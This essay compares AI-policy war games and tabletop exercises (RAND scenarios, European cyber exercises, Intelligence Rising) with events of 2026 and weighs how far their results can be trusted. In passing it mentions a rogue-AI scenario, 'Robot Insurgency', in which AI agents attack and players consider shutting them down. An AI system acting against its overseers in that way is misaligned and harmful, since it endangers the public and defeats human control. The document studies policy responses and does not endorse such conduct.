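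RAND also ran a biological scenario ten times with 119 players. In it, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, found that players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the exercises (2026), published under the same title, adds that containing the AI capability looked infeasible, so players preferred medical countermeasures and partnerships with companies. The US government made similar investments after the anthrax letters.

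### Exercises with serving officials

In 2026 RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran a table-top exercise once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members each time. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had funded and publicly backed the model's developer.

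State backing made restriction harder. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company that the government regarded as a strategic asset. Officials also had to rely on what the developer told them about the model's risks because they had no independent way to measure them. Some of their proposals would have limited access to FlowGPT. Then an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, and the government lost the influence it had gained by dealing with a single company. Officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterward they wanted thresholds agreed on in advance.

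The US Army ran a narrower exercise with executives from 14 technology companies and US Cyber Command. In its scenario, set in 2027, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses. Breaking Defense reported that Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, raised the possibility of accepting less human involvement in wartime than in peacetime. This would give defensive AI more autonomy without changing who controls the labs. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* drew on that exercise to urge governments to assess the most serious AI scenarios immediately, but called its findings preliminary.

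### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge helped develop, covers years of competition rather than a single emergency. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, usually one from each country. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and which AI research to pursue, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator works out the results, often with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI, and a final roll usually decides whether it is safe.

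*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In most games, governments competed through companies, which they funded, bought from or partnered with. In "a large minority of games" the states competed directly, which often involved nationalization. The paper also uses that term for public-private partnerships. American partnerships usually came late in the game, and the company often kept the final say over releasing its most advanced system. The US team very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act.

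This pattern partly reflects the facilitators' assumptions. When an American team attempted nationalization, they made it pass an extra test, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. These obstacles are realistic, but the games cannot show how strong they would be in a crisis.

Players changed course mainly when they learned that a rival was close to the most advanced AI. In quite a few games the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. In about a third of the most recent games, the competition for compute led China to invade Taiwan and seize TSMC's factories. Players also tended to try negotiating near the end, when there was too little time for a satisfactory agreement. In a few games they agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but they often broke the deal. Results were usually better when players built trust early or paused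 before reaching AGI. But no team delayed releasing its most advanced system over an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

### How the responses compare

The table compares what players did or favored. The RAND reports mostly describe discussion themes rather than votes, so exact frequencies are missing for some responses.

| Exercise | Runs | Take over or direct labs | Restrict AI | Retaliate or attack | Negotiate |
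|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | No takeover reported; partnerships discussed | Shutdown of risky machines, in all runs | Against the AI agents, in all runs; against China if it was guilty | With China over a rogue AI, in all runs |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Often support for labs | Some would trade part of the US lead for safety | Some wanted to counter China's progress | Some wanted an understanding with China |
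| Viral Uplift | 10 | Partnerships with companies | Disputed | Disputed | Not a main finding |
| European cyber exercises | 3 | Funding and purchasing as leverage for information | Limits on access among the proposals | Not a main finding | Cooperation with allies |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Often, late in the game, counting partnerships | Some earlier pauses; no delay at release | In quite a few games | Often near the end, usually unsuccessful |

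Robot Insurgency offers the most direct comparison between causes, because the same players faced an unknown attacker and then a rogue AI. They considered force against China before they knew the attacker was an AI, and wanted China's help afterward. But the damage had also spread by then, so the shift may not be due to the cause alone. Players facing the AI threat were also more interested in shutdowns and joint action than players in Two Moonshots, where the threat came from a foreign state. Having the government run the labs was not the players' main proposal in either scenario.

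In three cyber war games described by The Republic of Agora (2025), greater doubt about whether a government was behind an attack made responses slower and more tentative. "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action," one player said. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made players more aggressive and more willing to accept disruptive precautions.

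### How far to trust the results

Players usually know what interests the people who invited them, and may say what they think those people want to hear. Intelligence Rising is partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote about the results, and many players already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. RAND's series has received money from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also support work on those risks, though RAND says that donors do not influence its findings. Matt Chessen, who co-wrote the Two Moonshots report, had already argued for a large national AGI project modeled on the Apollo program in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025). People who design a scenario influence which options seem natural to the players, though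 that does not mean Chessen steered them.

A scenario's design can also steer players toward a particular response. The company in Two Moonshots asks for government support, so helping it is an easier choice than taking it over. Mengesha and colleagues describe an older example, in which 12 of 15 scenarios that the US government used for emergency planning involved terrorism, skewing the resulting list of needs toward it. They recommend choosing the main variables in advance, such as whether the harm was intentional, and writing a scenario for every combination. Three yes-or-no variables would produce eight scenarios. RAND could apply this method by giving different groups the same blackout with different culprits.

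Serving officials are often absent from these games. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. One run had a single government player, and another was made up entirely of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no government agency among the main types of group that played Intelligence Rising. Serving officials did play in the European exercises, but even they do not have to face voters, investors or judges after a game.

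The designers mainly reply that they are not trying to forecast. Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues think US policy on AGI will probably develop through crises, so officials should find out beforehand what information and powers they lack. They invited people from many backgrounds because nobody knows which expertise a real crisis will require. In future runs, they may let players identify the attacker quickly to see how that changes the response. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of the biases in their game and want other teams to build their own games for comparison.

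This is a good defense of using the exercises to find gaps. If several groups independently discover that nobody knows how to shut down a network of robots, the government has a problem even if the scenario is unlikely. But it does not justify treating the players' preferences as evidence of what a president would do.

### Comparison with 2026

Several of the gaps that players found also appeared in real events. The European officials had to rely on FlowGPT's developer, and Washington learned about encryption weaknesses from the labs that found them. After the AI-enabled attacks in Taiwan, officials gave defensive advice without naming a culprit, much as RAND's players had looked for measures that did not depend on attribution. Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked for defensive AI, as some players had in every run of Robot Insurgency.

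Players in that scenario had also wanted a back channel to China. In May 2026, Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI, according to CNAS. In September, the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents, without the kind of catastrophe that RAND had simulated. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but apparently dropped the threat, which is consistent with how rare such orders were in Intelligence Rising.

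Other events match the game less well. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, and OpenAI halted a model's rollout over safety concerns, whereas no Intelligence Rising team had delayed releasing its most advanced system. The real models were less powerful than those in the game's final turns, so the labs had less to gain from rushing. Even so, players' behavior may be a poor guide to companies that have customers and reputations to protect.

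RAND's format also assumes that senior officials meet, hear from experts and compare options before anyone acts. The Commerce Department says it issued its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without an interagency review. An exercise that starts with a meeting of senior officials cannot show what happens when one department acts alone.
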